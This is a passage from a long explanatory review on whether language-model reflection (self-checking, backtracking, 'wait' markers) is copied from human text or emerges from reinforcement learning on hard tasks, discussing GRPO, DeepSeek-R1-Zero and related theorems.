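# Is reflection in language models copied from human text, or would any hard enough task produce it?

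## Reflection in language models and two explanations of it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes revise what they have written. For example, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, asked a model how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". The model went through the word one letter at a time, missed one of the two adjacent r's, and counted 2. The word "Wait" appeared next, and the model then spelled "raspberry" out again, counted three r's, attributed the earlier 2 to a quick reading, and gave 3 as its final answer.

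Researchers call this behaviour reflection, and they disagree about where it comes from. One explanation is that models copy it from the written second thoughts of people or other models. The other is that checking and revising one's own steps is a good way to solve hard problems, so training on hard enough problems would produce it even without examples to copy. The raspberry example shows how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. Muennighoff and colleagues had trained their model on 1,000 pieces of reasoning written by a Google model. When their model was about to stop at an answer of 2, the researchers blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and inserted "Wait" themselves.

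### How models learn to write out their reasoning

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In next-token prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a real text. Pretraining is next-token prediction on a vast body of text, mostly from the web, books and computer code. Many developers add a late stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller, selected mixture of text, often rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

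A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes between a question and its answer. Users of earlier models got one by asking for it, for instance by telling the model to think step by step. Newer "reasoning models" write one unprompted, and developers train them to do this in two main ways. The first, fine-tuning on reasoning traces, is further training in next-token prediction on written records of step-by-step reasoning, which today come mostly from another model. The second, outcome-reward reinforcement learning (RL), needs no such records. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks only the final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Zero-RL is outcome-reward RL applied to a base model without first fine-tuning it on traces.

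A common method for outcome-reward RL is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used for its reasoning models. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer *i* earns a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. GRPO then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

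The quantity *A<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's advantage. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. It also limits the size of each change and applies a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

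GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so an idle phrase in a right answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO also cannot reward a move that none of the sampled answers contains.

Released models usually mix these stages, which makes the origin of any one habit hard to trace. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a zero-RL model, made by applying reinforcement learning (RL) directly to a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The better-known R1 went through more stages. DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on reasoning traces, some of which R1-Zero had written and human annotators had corrected, and then applied RL. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, fine-tuned the original base model on these and about 200,000 other examples, and applied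 RL again. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that human-like patterns in R1's reasoning may therefore come largely from selected data, and are not necessarily a rediscovery of how people think.

### What counts as reflection

Reflection means examining earlier reasoning, judging it, and changing what comes next because of that judgement. This definition follows *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025), which describes reflection as a form of metacognition, the psychologists' term for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Psychologists use that term more strictly than most people who write about language models. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note that authors often apply it to any revision of a model's output.

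The last part of the definition, the change, excludes a lot of text that looks reflective. Marjanović and colleagues print a trace in which R1 works out how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The model correctly gets 3. It then writes "Wait, let me make sure", repeats the sum, looks for another way to read the question, and gets 3 each time. The trace contains examination and judgement, but the answer doesn't change. Phrases like "wait" and "let me check" are reflection markers. They usually introduce reflection, but they can also introduce a check that changes nothing, or no check at all. Backtracking is a narrower term that means abandoning one or more steps and continuing from an earlier point.

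Essential AI's paper distinguishes self-reflection, in which a model examines its own reasoning, from reflection on reasoning from another source, such as a different model. This matters for experiments because researchers can plant an error in reasoning from another source and know exactly where it is. To study self-reflection, they need errors the model made unaided, which tend to occur on the questions that are hardest for it.

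Reflection can also be explicit, when the output names an error in the earlier reasoning, or implicit, when the model recovers from the error without mentioning it. Implicit reflection is hard to measure because the output doesn't mention the error. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* counts it as implicit reflection when a model reads faulty reasoning and gets the right answer without naming an error. This rule is workable, but it would also count a model that ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem from scratch.

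A further distinction, between noticing an error and acting on it, comes from the psychologists Nelson and Narens. In their 1990 framework, as summarised in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), an object level performs the task and a meta-level oversees it. Monitoring gives the meta-level information about accuracy, and control adjusts the object level's behaviour. Either can occur without the other. A model that remarks on an odd-looking result in its trace but builds on it anyway shows monitoring without control. A model that rechecks every answer twice shows control without monitoring, because it treats right and wrong answers alike. Reflection in the full sense requires both.

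### Tasks on which fixed answers fail

The claim that hard tasks produce reflection is about a certain class of tasks, which the statistical term IID helps describe. Cases are IID, or independent and identically distributed, when each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution, like repeated throws of the same die. If training and test cases are all IID, a fixed rule from inputs to answers can in principle be enough, because a rule that did well on a large sample of cases will do about as well on the next ones.

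Tasks can depart from this in two ways. The test cases may differ from the training cases, because the world has shifted or the rules have changed. For example, a model may be trained on three-digit sums and then tested on twenty-digit ones, or its instructions may change halfway through a job. Liu and colleagues cite a closely matching definition by Fleig-Goldstein, who describes "meta-reflection" as the capacity to maintain performance by changing strategy when a task's constraints change and the old strategy would do worse.

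The world may instead stay the same while the system's own earlier steps change what it faces next. This happens in every chain of thought. During pretraining, the text before each predicted token was written by someone else. When the model writes its own reasoning, more and more of that text is its own, including its mistakes. Once the raspberry trace contained a count of 2, every later step had to continue from text with an error in it. Muennighoff and colleagues rely on the same contrast when they distinguish sequential computation, in which later steps build on earlier ones, from parallel computation, such as a majority vote over independent attempts.

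Tasks with many dependent steps and unfamiliar tasks are both called non-IID, but a task can be one without being the other. A puzzle of a familiar type may take fifty dependent steps, and an unfamiliar question may take only one. An argument that a changing world favours reflection therefore does not by itself show that long chains of steps favour it, or the reverse.

### The copying explanation

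Under the copying explanation, models reflect because their training text contains reflection. Corrections are common in human writing, including forum threads where one poster finds a slip in another's algebra, lecture transcripts, and comments on computer code. To predict such text well, a model has to give a correction high probability where there is an error and low probability where there is none, which requires some internal way to tell the two cases apart. Training on next-token prediction could therefore teach a model to notice and repair errors, as well as to use the wording of corrections.

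Later training adds more examples of reflection. Most of these reasoning traces come from other models, but those models were also trained on human text, so the reflection still comes indirectly from people. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) observes that reasoning models seem to imitate human ways of reasoning, as one would expect if reflection is copied. Reinforcement learning provides no examples to copy, but it also fits this explanation because it can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes. If some of those attempts contain reflection inherited from human text, and those attempts do better, reward will make reflection more common without having created it.

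According to the copying explanation, reflection may be useful, but its usefulness alone would not have produced it. Without reflection in the training text, a hard task would lead to some other behaviour or to failure.

### The convergence explanation

The convergence explanation is that training on hard enough non-IID tasks produces reflection wherever the data comes from. The name recalls convergent evolution, in which birds and bats evolved wings separately because flight is useful.

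The argument starts from the fact that some step in a long or changeable task will eventually go wrong, so no fixed sequence of steps can succeed reliably. A system that tests its intermediate results and repairs the faulty ones will reach more correct final answers than one that doesn't, provided the testing works often enough to be worthwhile. Outcome-reward training favours whatever leads to correct final answers, so it should favour testing and repairing even without demonstrations of either. DeepSeek-AI, which claims that self-reflection emerged in R1-Zero during reinforcement learning, adds that demonstrations might even do harm, because a model that imitates people may never explore "non-human-like reasoning pathways".

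The explanation that any hard enough task would produce reflection is consistent with models reflecting in English. A model that already writes English will naturally check its work in English, and a system without language would have to check its work in whatever medium it uses for its steps.

The explanation based on task difficulty is weakest on how reflection first appears. Reward cannot favour revision until an attempt happens to include a revision that helps, and a model that has never seen one might take impossibly long to produce it by chance. A defender can reply that the first revision may be very crude, and that even doing a sum twice and keeping the second result would give reward something to reinforce. The main disagreement between the two explanations is probably over how often such crude revisions occur by chance, which is an empirical question.

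Both explanations are also hard to refute. If a system fails to reflect, a defender of convergence can always say that the task was not hard enough, unless theory settles in advance which tasks are. A defender of copying can always suppose, when a system reflects with no apparent source, that there is one somewhere in the few trillion tokens it was trained on. Experiments in which researchers know or control all of a model's training text are so important for this reason.

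### A mixed view, and three separate questions

Both explanations could be partly right. A model may learn the words of reflection from human text, and reward during training may then select how it uses them.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, explain how this might happen. They borrow from historical linguistics the idea that a grammatical marker needs a source already in use. English speakers used "going to" for motion before they made it a marker of the future, and "wait" would likewise need a source in the training text. Reward then acts on the word through the shared advantage. If "wait" often comes just before a recheck, and rechecks sometimes catch errors, training will make "wait" more probable wherever it appears in a successful answer, even where there was no error to catch. This strengthens the link from the word to the recheck, but not necessarily the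 link from an error to the word.

Kou and colleagues also consider two rival accounts. Reward might improve the detection of errors, so that the model writes "wait" when it has found one. Or it might reinforce "wait" only because the word happened to accompany success, even though it does nothing. Inserting "wait" after a correct step would help to test these accounts. If the word has become a trigger for rechecking, the model should often go on to revise the step, whereas on either rival account the insertion should change little. If "wait" reflects better error detection, it should also appear more reliably after errors as training goes on, which would distinguish the first rival from the second.

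The mixed view is coherent because the original question contains three questions: where the form (the particular words) comes from, where the ability to find and fix a fault comes from, and what makes a model use that ability at a given moment. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between ability and use. It separates reasoning mechanisms, which are single operations such as verifying a result or backtracking, from the heuristics that determine when each mechanism is used.

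In the raspberry example, the researchers supplied the form by inserting the word. They also prompted its use, because the model would otherwise have stopped at 2. The ability to recount was the model's own, but the example cannot show whether it came from pretraining or from the 1,000 traces. Form, use and ability should also be distinguished in larger bodies of evidence. A count of how often a model writes "wait" is direct evidence of form but much weaker evidence of ability, and the count may rise during reinforcement learning only because use has changed.

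The answer matters for systems that never read human text, such as those that learn only from games, sensors or simulations. If reflection is copied from human text, these systems have nothing to copy, and engineers who want them to check their own steps will have to build that ability in. If hard enough tasks produce reflection, these systems should learn to revise their steps without seeing examples, possibly in a form that people would find hard to recognise.

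## Theory: when revising one's own steps is the best policy

Checking one's work takes time and sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one, so a system that maximises reward should do it only under certain conditions, some of which researchers have derived mathematically. The oldest results come from programs that learned to play racing games by imitation, well before large language models existed.

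### Compounding error

In imitation learning, a program trains on recordings of an expert and learns to predict what the expert would do in each situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, explained why a program can predict the expert well and still perform badly. Standard learning theory assumes that cases are independent and identically distributed, but the program's own actions determine which situations come next. If the program is driving a car around a track, for example, a small steering error puts the car nearer the edge than the expert ever drove. The program has no examples for that position, so it is more likely to err again, and the next error takes it further from the recorded situations.

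Suppose the imitator errs at rate *ε* in situations the expert visits, and the task lasts *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved that the imitator's expected total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²*ε*. Roughly, the first error can happen at any of the *T* steps, with probability *ε* at each, and the imitator may then incur a cost of 1 on every remaining step. If each error affected only its own step, the extra cost would be just *Tε*.

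On some problems the number of mistakes does grow this fast. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence task in which each output depends on the one before, and gives a formula for the expected number of mistakes. A predictor with an error rate of 0.1% makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps if it always receives the correct previous output. According to the formula, it can make about 4.7 if it has to work from its own outputs, and about 17.7 over 200 steps, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the mistakes.

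A language model faces a similar difficulty when it continues its own chain of thought. How much this matters depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action, followed by expert play, can add to the total loss. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra loss is then at most *uTε*, where *T* is the length of the task and *ε* is the learner's error rate in the situations it gets itself into. If an expert could recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the extra loss grows only in proportion to *T*. If a mistake can't be repaired, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the extra loss can again grow quadratically. Most mistakes in written reasoning can be repaired because the model can write a correction below them, but a program that has deleted a file may be unable to restore it.

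Ross and colleagues tried to lower the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions led to. They let the learner act, asked the expert what to do in those situations, and retrained the learner on all the answers collected so far. This showed the learner how to recover from its own mistakes. Human text also contains many recoveries, but from human mistakes. If the copying explanation is right, models should be best at repairing the kinds of mistake that people make and write about.

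Repairing errors can help much more on a long task than on a short one. Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability 2% and needs 100 right steps in a row. Only 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%, of its attempts will be free of error. If it catches and repairs 90% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.2%, and about 82% of attempts succeed. On a 10-step task, the same repair rate would raise success from 82% to 98%. With repair, the model does about as well on 1,000 steps as it did on 100 without it.

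### The cost of false alarms

The arithmetic above assumes that the model never objects to a right step. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analysed what happens when it does. In their simplified setting, the model proposes a step, which is right with probability *μ*, and then labels the step right or wrong. If the label is "wrong", the model discards the step and proposes another. The checking can fail in two ways: it accepts a wrong step with probability *e*<sub>+</sub>, and it rejects a right one with probability *e*<sub>−</sub>. Any wrong step that gets through ruins the attempt. The probability that an accepted step is right is therefore

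*μ*(1 − *e*<sub>−</sub>) / [*μ*(1 − *e*<sub>−</sub>) + (1 − *μ*)*e*<sub>+</sub>]

Yu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited tries, checking raises accuracy if and only if *e*<sub>+</sub> + *e*<sub>−</sub> is below 1. Labels assigned at random make the sum exactly 1, so any checker better than chance helps. The table applies their formula to the 100-step task, with a 2% error rate and a checker that misses 10% of errors.

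| Right steps rejected | Attempts that succeed | Tries per accepted step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 1.02 |
| 5% | 81% | 1.07 |
| 50% | 67% | 2.03 |
| 90% | 13% | 10 |

With unlimited tries, false alarms mostly just add time until they become very common. In the last row, the checker rejects right and wrong steps equally often, and ten times the work brings no improvement.

Unlimited tries are a generous assumption. At the opposite extreme, a model answers once, checks the answer, and may try again only once if the check rejects it. Let *p* be the chance that any one try is right, *d* the share of wrong answers the check rejects, and *a* the share of right answers it rejects. If the second try is independent of the first, checking changes accuracy by *p*(1 − *p*)(*d* − *a*). Checking therefore helps when *d* > *a*, which is the same condition as before, because *d* is 1 minus the rate of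 missed errors. But the size of the gain now depends on difficulty, and harder tasks don't always make reflection more valuable. A check with *d* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.2 adds 10 percentage points when the model is right half the time, but only about 2 when it is right 5% or 95% of the time. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because a model sees its first try when it writes the second and may repeat the mistake.

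Yu and colleagues also consider backtracking, where the model goes back a step after rejecting *m* proposals in a row from the same position. They prove that on long enough problems, backtracking beats retrying from the same position if two conditions hold. First, the checker must reject steps more often from hopeless positions than from sound ones, since otherwise the model abandons sound positions too readily. Second, *m* must exceed 1/(1 − *α*), where *α* is the rejection rate from sound positions. With the checker in the table's third row, *α* is about 0.51, so the model would need at least three tries before going back. On short problems, backtracking can do more harm than good.

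These results show how good a checker has to be, but not how a model might acquire one. In the experiments accompanying the theorem, Yu and colleagues taught their models to check by training them on correct labels from an expert verifier, such as a rule-based program.

### Known problems and unknown ones

Because errors compound, repair is useful to a system that makes mistakes. Showing that even an ideal learner should reflect would support the convergence explanation more strongly. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to establish when this is so. They study what they call reflective exploration, in which a model takes an exploratory step, returns to an earlier state, and takes a different action from there. A sentence such as "Let's reconsider the geometric relationship" counts as the return. This definition is close to backtracking and does not require the model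 to have judged the step it abandons.

RL theory usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, and rewards. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that if the process is fixed and known, some optimal policy is deterministic and never reflects. Each state has a best action, and a policy that always takes it has nothing to correct. A policy that goes wrong and then recovers reaches the same place later. If extra steps aren't penalised, the two policies can earn the same reward, though the objective still doesn't favour the one that recovers. Zhang and colleagues offer this tie as a partial explanation of why long, self-correcting answers appear in RL at all.

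The result changes when the agent doesn't know which problem it faces. In Bayes-adaptive RL, the agent starts with a probability for each possible problem and updates these probabilities as it observes rewards. Consider a tree in which two left-or-right choices lead to one of four leaves. One leaf, equally likely to be any of the four, has a reward of 1. A fixed policy that goes down the tree once finds the reward with probability 1/4. An adaptive policy tries a leaf and, if the reward isn't there, rules that leaf out and goes back to try another, so it always finds the reward eventually. With *T* choices instead of two, the fixed policy's expected reward is 1/2<sup>*T*</sup> and the adaptive policy's is still 1. An adaptive policy can therefore do exponentially better than a fixed one (Theorem 4.2).

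That exponential advantage requires an exponential amount of work, which the theorem does not penalize. In a tree with ten binary choices, the adaptive policy visits about 512 of the 1,024 leaves on average.

The comparison in Zhang and colleagues' proof also has a gap, because the problem includes a move from a leaf back to the root, but the calculation lets the fixed policy go down the tree only once. A policy with no memory could choose at random at every fork and return to the root after each miss. In the four-leaf tree, it would find the reward within four tries about 68% of the time. In large trees, it would succeed about 63% of the time if it had as many tries as there are leaves. Remembering which leaves have failed improves on this, but by far less than an exponential factor, so most of the advantage comes from trying again. This supports the convergence explanation, which relies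 on crude first revisions being useful.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a small artificial task. A model writes a string from the symbols 0, 1 and 2, and earns a reward once it has written the prompt symbol three times in a row. It has 29 steps, just enough for a string that contains all 27 possible triplets. The prompt is always 0 or 1 during training, and 2 at test time. A small transformer trained with ordinary RL soon learned to write 000 and 111, but failed when the prompt was 2. Their method, BARL (Bayes-Adaptive RL for LLM Reasoning), succeeded on that prompt. BARL gives the model credit for writing any candidate triplet it has not yet tried, so the model learns to move on when a triplet brings no reward. BARL did even better when the researchers narrowed the candidates to 000, 111 and 222.

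BARL's success depends on information that ordinary RL doesn't receive. Its list of candidates already includes the answer to the test, and its training objective directly rewards switching to something new. The experiment shows that a model will learn to switch strategies if researchers reward switching, but it gives no reason to expect the same when they reward only correct answers. Zhang and colleagues say that ordinary RL does not guarantee that a model will learn to switch.

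### Applying the argument to language models

The adaptive policy in the tree learns from feedback, because an empty leaf shows at once that the guess was wrong. A language model answering a question normally gets no such signal. When a model counts two r's in "raspberry", it receives no new input showing that 2 is wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are unavailable at test time, and their method relies on the trained model to estimate them from its own text. The model therefore needs an internal check, which will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the agent in the four-leaf tree has a check that rejects 90% of empty leaves and 10% of rewarded ones, and guesses at random if it rejects all four. It ends at the right leaf about 79% of the time. With a check that rejects half of all leaves, whether empty or rewarded, it does no better than the original 25%. The case for an ideal learner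 therefore depends on Yu and colleagues' condition that checks must be better than chance.

A second difficulty is how to define the state. Zhang and colleagues contrast a Markovian policy, which depends only on the current state, with an adaptive one, which depends on the whole history. But a language model's state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, including abandoned attempts, so a model trained with ordinary RL can condition on its earlier failures. Zhang and colleagues reply in a footnote that the full history would also include past rewards. That difference exists during training but not in use, when there are no rewards to observe. The form of the policy therefore does not prevent ordinary RL from producing reflection.

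Theorem 4.1 still leaves open the possibility of memorising, but only if the training problems recur. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model with GRPO over several passes through the same problems while limiting its answers to 32 tokens. The model learned to skip the reasoning and write only the final answer. Its accuracy on the training problems eventually matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new ones. If every training problem is new, or there are too many to store, a model can't earn reward this way. It may also be unable to compute a hard answer in one go, in which case the perfect non-reflective policy exists in theory but the model can't carry it out.

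Results on real mathematics suggest that memorising is not the usual outcome. Zhang and colleagues trained a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and tested it on four standard benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO raised its average accuracy from 25.6% to 58.4%, so the model learned something that carried over to new problems. BARL reached 60.3% with up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO. Judging by keywords, the untrained model reflected more often than the BARL-trained one, despite being much less accurate.

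The Bayes-adaptive argument therefore gives some support to the convergence explanation, but mainly for tasks that are non-IID because they are unfamiliar. A long task made of familiar steps can satisfy Theorem 4.1, and the best policy there is to get each step right the first time. The argument from compounding error does apply to long tasks, because real learners get some steps wrong.

### Learning to backtrack from outcome rewards

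None of these results shows that training leads to reflection. Two theorems published in 2026 each describe how a simplified model changes during training.

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) compares imitation with outcome-reward RL on a task that requires backtracking. The paper represents reasoning as a walk through a graph. The path leads from a starting point to a fork with *W* branches, one of which ends at a target. Each branch contains *K* "diamonds" in a row, each a pair of points joined by *L* parallel edges. A walker that has entered the wrong branch must go back through all *K* diamonds to reach the fork.

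Their model's next move depends only on the edge it has just crossed and the direction of crossing. It has no information about which branch holds the target, so it can't memorise the way there. Pretraining has already taught it which moves the graph allows, and it gives each of them equal probability, including moves backwards. Wei and Kim then continue training in one of two ways. The imitator learns from shortest paths to the targets. The RL model generates its own walks and receives a reward for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each step.

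Wei and Kim prove that the imitator learns to go forward with near certainty but learns nothing about going back, because a perfect path contains no backward moves. Its probabilities for going back stay where pretraining left them. To leave a wrong branch, the imitator must pass a point in every diamond where only one of *L* + 1 moves leads further out. Any other move turns it round, and its forward habit then carries it all the way back to the dead end. Its expected time to find a target therefore grows as *WL<sup>K</sup>*. The RL model learns to continue in whichever direction it is going, including backwards out of a branch, and needs time proportional only to *WK*. In a simulation with 15 branches (*W*), 15 diamonds per branch (*K*) and 5 parallel edges (*L*), the RL model's expected time settled at 900 steps, while the factor *L<sup>K</sup>* in the imitator's expected time is about 30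 billion.

This is evidence that reward produces backtracking where copying fails, but only when the imitator saw nothing but perfect paths. Wei and Kim also prove that a model trained to imitate the RL model's walks, including the wrong turns, becomes just as efficient. A model that learned from human text with corrections in it would be closer to this imitator than to the first. The theorem does show that polished solutions are poor training data, and that outcome rewards can make up for what they leave out.

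The RL model also started with the ability to make every backward move, and reward only made those moves more consistent. It doesn't need to judge whether it has gone wrong, because the only available move at a dead end is back, and an external program stops the walk when it reaches the target. The model learns backtracking, but not the examination and judgement that reflection also requires.

Whether RL teaches a model to judge its work is less clear. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's policy into a part that generates solutions and a part that decides when to revise them. In its arithmetic tests, RL generalised better than supervised fine-tuning mainly because it improved those decisions. Yu and colleagues found that RL made very small transformers reflect more often without reliably reducing their checking errors. The two findings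 may be compatible. A model that revised too rarely or too often could make better decisions just by changing how often it revises, without getting better at telling right steps from wrong ones.

### Tasks that are too hard to learn from

Hard tasks are central to the convergence explanation, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) shows that difficulty can also prevent learning. In the paper's task, the model is given two separate chains of *n* points each, as a jumbled list of links, and a starting point on one of them. It has to name the last point of that chain, and is rewarded only if its answer is right.

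The paper proves, under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always solve this task in a single step, so it has to write intermediate steps. Several ways of writing these steps earn nearly full reward. The model can follow the links one by one to the end, or wander back and forth along the right chain until it happens to reach the end.

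To analyse training, Ran-Milo and colleagues use a transformer with one simplified layer. They train only part of it, with exact gradients instead of the noisy estimates that real training uses. They also assume the model starts with a slight preference for following links forwards over backwards and some tendency to jump between chains.

Their main result is that if some of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns to follow the links forwards in a time that grows only as *n*². What it learns also works from starting points further back than any in training. (The proof requires the remaining examples to be very long, but their experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary.) If every example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with *n*. This is because an untrained model that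 starts far away will almost certainly jump at some point, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Its reward therefore hardly depends on what it does, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained with outcome-reward RL to solve systems of arithmetic equations. They tested it on problems at difficulty level 15.

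| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did far better after training on easier problems than after training only on problems like those in the test. Training only on very easy problems also failed.

Step-by-step reasoning emerges here, without backtracking. Training makes backward moves rarer because each point in the chain has a link that shows where to go next, and a model that follows it has no reason to return. In Wei and Kim's graph, by contrast, nothing at the fork indicates the right branch, so some wrong turns are unavoidable and being able to go back helps. Backtracking is useful in a long task only if the right move is sometimes hidden or the model sometimes fails to make it.

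### From a useful habit to a learned one

Both theorems about training assume a model that already makes the useful move some of the time. Wei and Kim give their model every backward move in advance, and Ran-Milo and colleagues assume a slight preference for going forwards. This starting point matters because the usual learning signal for a move is proportional to how often the model currently makes it. Wei and Kim's equations contain this factor, but for simplicity they update the model using only the sign of the signal. This makes updates for rare moves as large as those for common ones, whereas in real training they are smaller.

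Whether helpful revisions are too rare to learn from depends on the size of the training run. Suppose a run samples 16 answers to each of 10,000 questions, or 160,000 answers. If one answer in 10,000 contains a helpful revision, the run will include about 16 of them, which may be enough for the reward to reinforce revision. If the figure is one in a billion, the run will almost certainly include none, however useful revision would have been.

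Theory therefore supports one part of the convergence explanation, that a system benefits from revising its steps when mistakes can be repaired, its checks are better than chance, and it can't get the answer right the first time. None of these conditions requires human text. But training doesn't always produce a habit that would help, and a model pretrained on examples of humans correcting mistakes starts much closer to this one.

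## Reinforcement learning runs that start from human text

The best-known evidence that a model can learn to reflect without demonstrations is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the zero-RL model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025. It wrote more and more reflection during a run that rewarded correct answers, regardless of how it reached them. But it had already been trained on trillions of tokens, mostly human text, and researchers disagree about how much of the reflection was present before the run.

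### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and trained it on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check. After *Nature* published the work in September 2025, Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* described the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek also gave a reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning between special tags. The prompt included an instruction to think before answering, but no instruction to check or revise anything.

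The run lasted 10,400 steps, and each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. With that many answers, the reward can reinforce even revisions that the model makes very rarely at first.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. To track reflection, three experts chose ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but", and DeepSeek counted them in the model's output. The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this sudden increase an "aha moment".

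The phrase "aha moment" comes from an answer by an intermediate version of the model, which was solving √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. It squared both sides twice, reached an equation in *x*<sup>4</sup>, and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation. In the excerpt DeepSeek printed, the new attempt begins by squaring both sides, as before, and then breaks off. The excerpt doesn't show the model finding an error or changing a step.

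The abstract of the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* stated that reasoning behaviours emerged "naturally" in R1-Zero. The later version lists self-reflection and verification among these behaviours and attributes them to "pure reinforcement learning".

The word counts are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave V3-Base and R1-Zero the same mathematics questions and found that R1-Zero's answers were about eight times as long, whether right or wrong. If DeepSeek counted words per answer, the listed words may make up no larger a share of the text than before. The model would still be reflecting more on each problem, but perhaps only because it was writing more overall.

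The aha moment may also have come when it did because the model had more room to write. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, so the model could keep checking where it would previously have run out of space. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in both length and accuracy to this change but does not connect it with the rise of "wait" at about the same time.

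### What the base model had read

Descriptions of R1-Zero often understate how much training the model had before reinforcement learning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that DeepSeek built it "without any supervised data", which is true only of fine-tuning data. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) refers to an "untrained base model". *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) goes further, saying that DeepSeek trained R1 "from a randomly initialized base".

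R1-Zero was pretrained before RL, as Marjanović and colleagues make clear, so it did not start as a randomly initialised network. This matters a great deal because a random network has read nothing, and if one had learned to reflect from rewards alone, the convergence explanation would almost certainly be right. R1-Zero's starting score on AIME confirms that it was pretrained. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but the model scored 15.6% at the start. A random network would rarely even write a number in the right place, so nearly all its answers would earn the same reward and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

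DeepSeek's own account of the role of pretraining is very close to the copying explanation. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* explains that V3-Base's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and concludes that the model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". This enabled the model to generate plausible solutions, and RL could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. Some of the web pages it trained on also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add such answers late in pretraining.

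The same supplement also contains an argument against copying. Human solutions used for fine-tuning often leave out reflection and verification, because people usually write up the approach that worked and not the ones they abandoned. DeepSeek therefore skipped fine-tuning, and Wei and Kim's result on perfect paths supports that choice. But V3-Base's pretraining text would still have contained many corrections.

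R1-Zero's output showed at least one obvious trace of this text. The model sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, which DeepSeek attributes to the mix of languages in V3-Base's training data.

### Reflection before and after reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues tested whether V3-Base reflected before RL. They gave it 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and sampled eight answers to each. The prompts used the template from the R1-Zero run. They searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each answer contained reflection. Combining the two methods filtered out many false positives. They left "wait" out of the search because it often appeared where there was no reflection.

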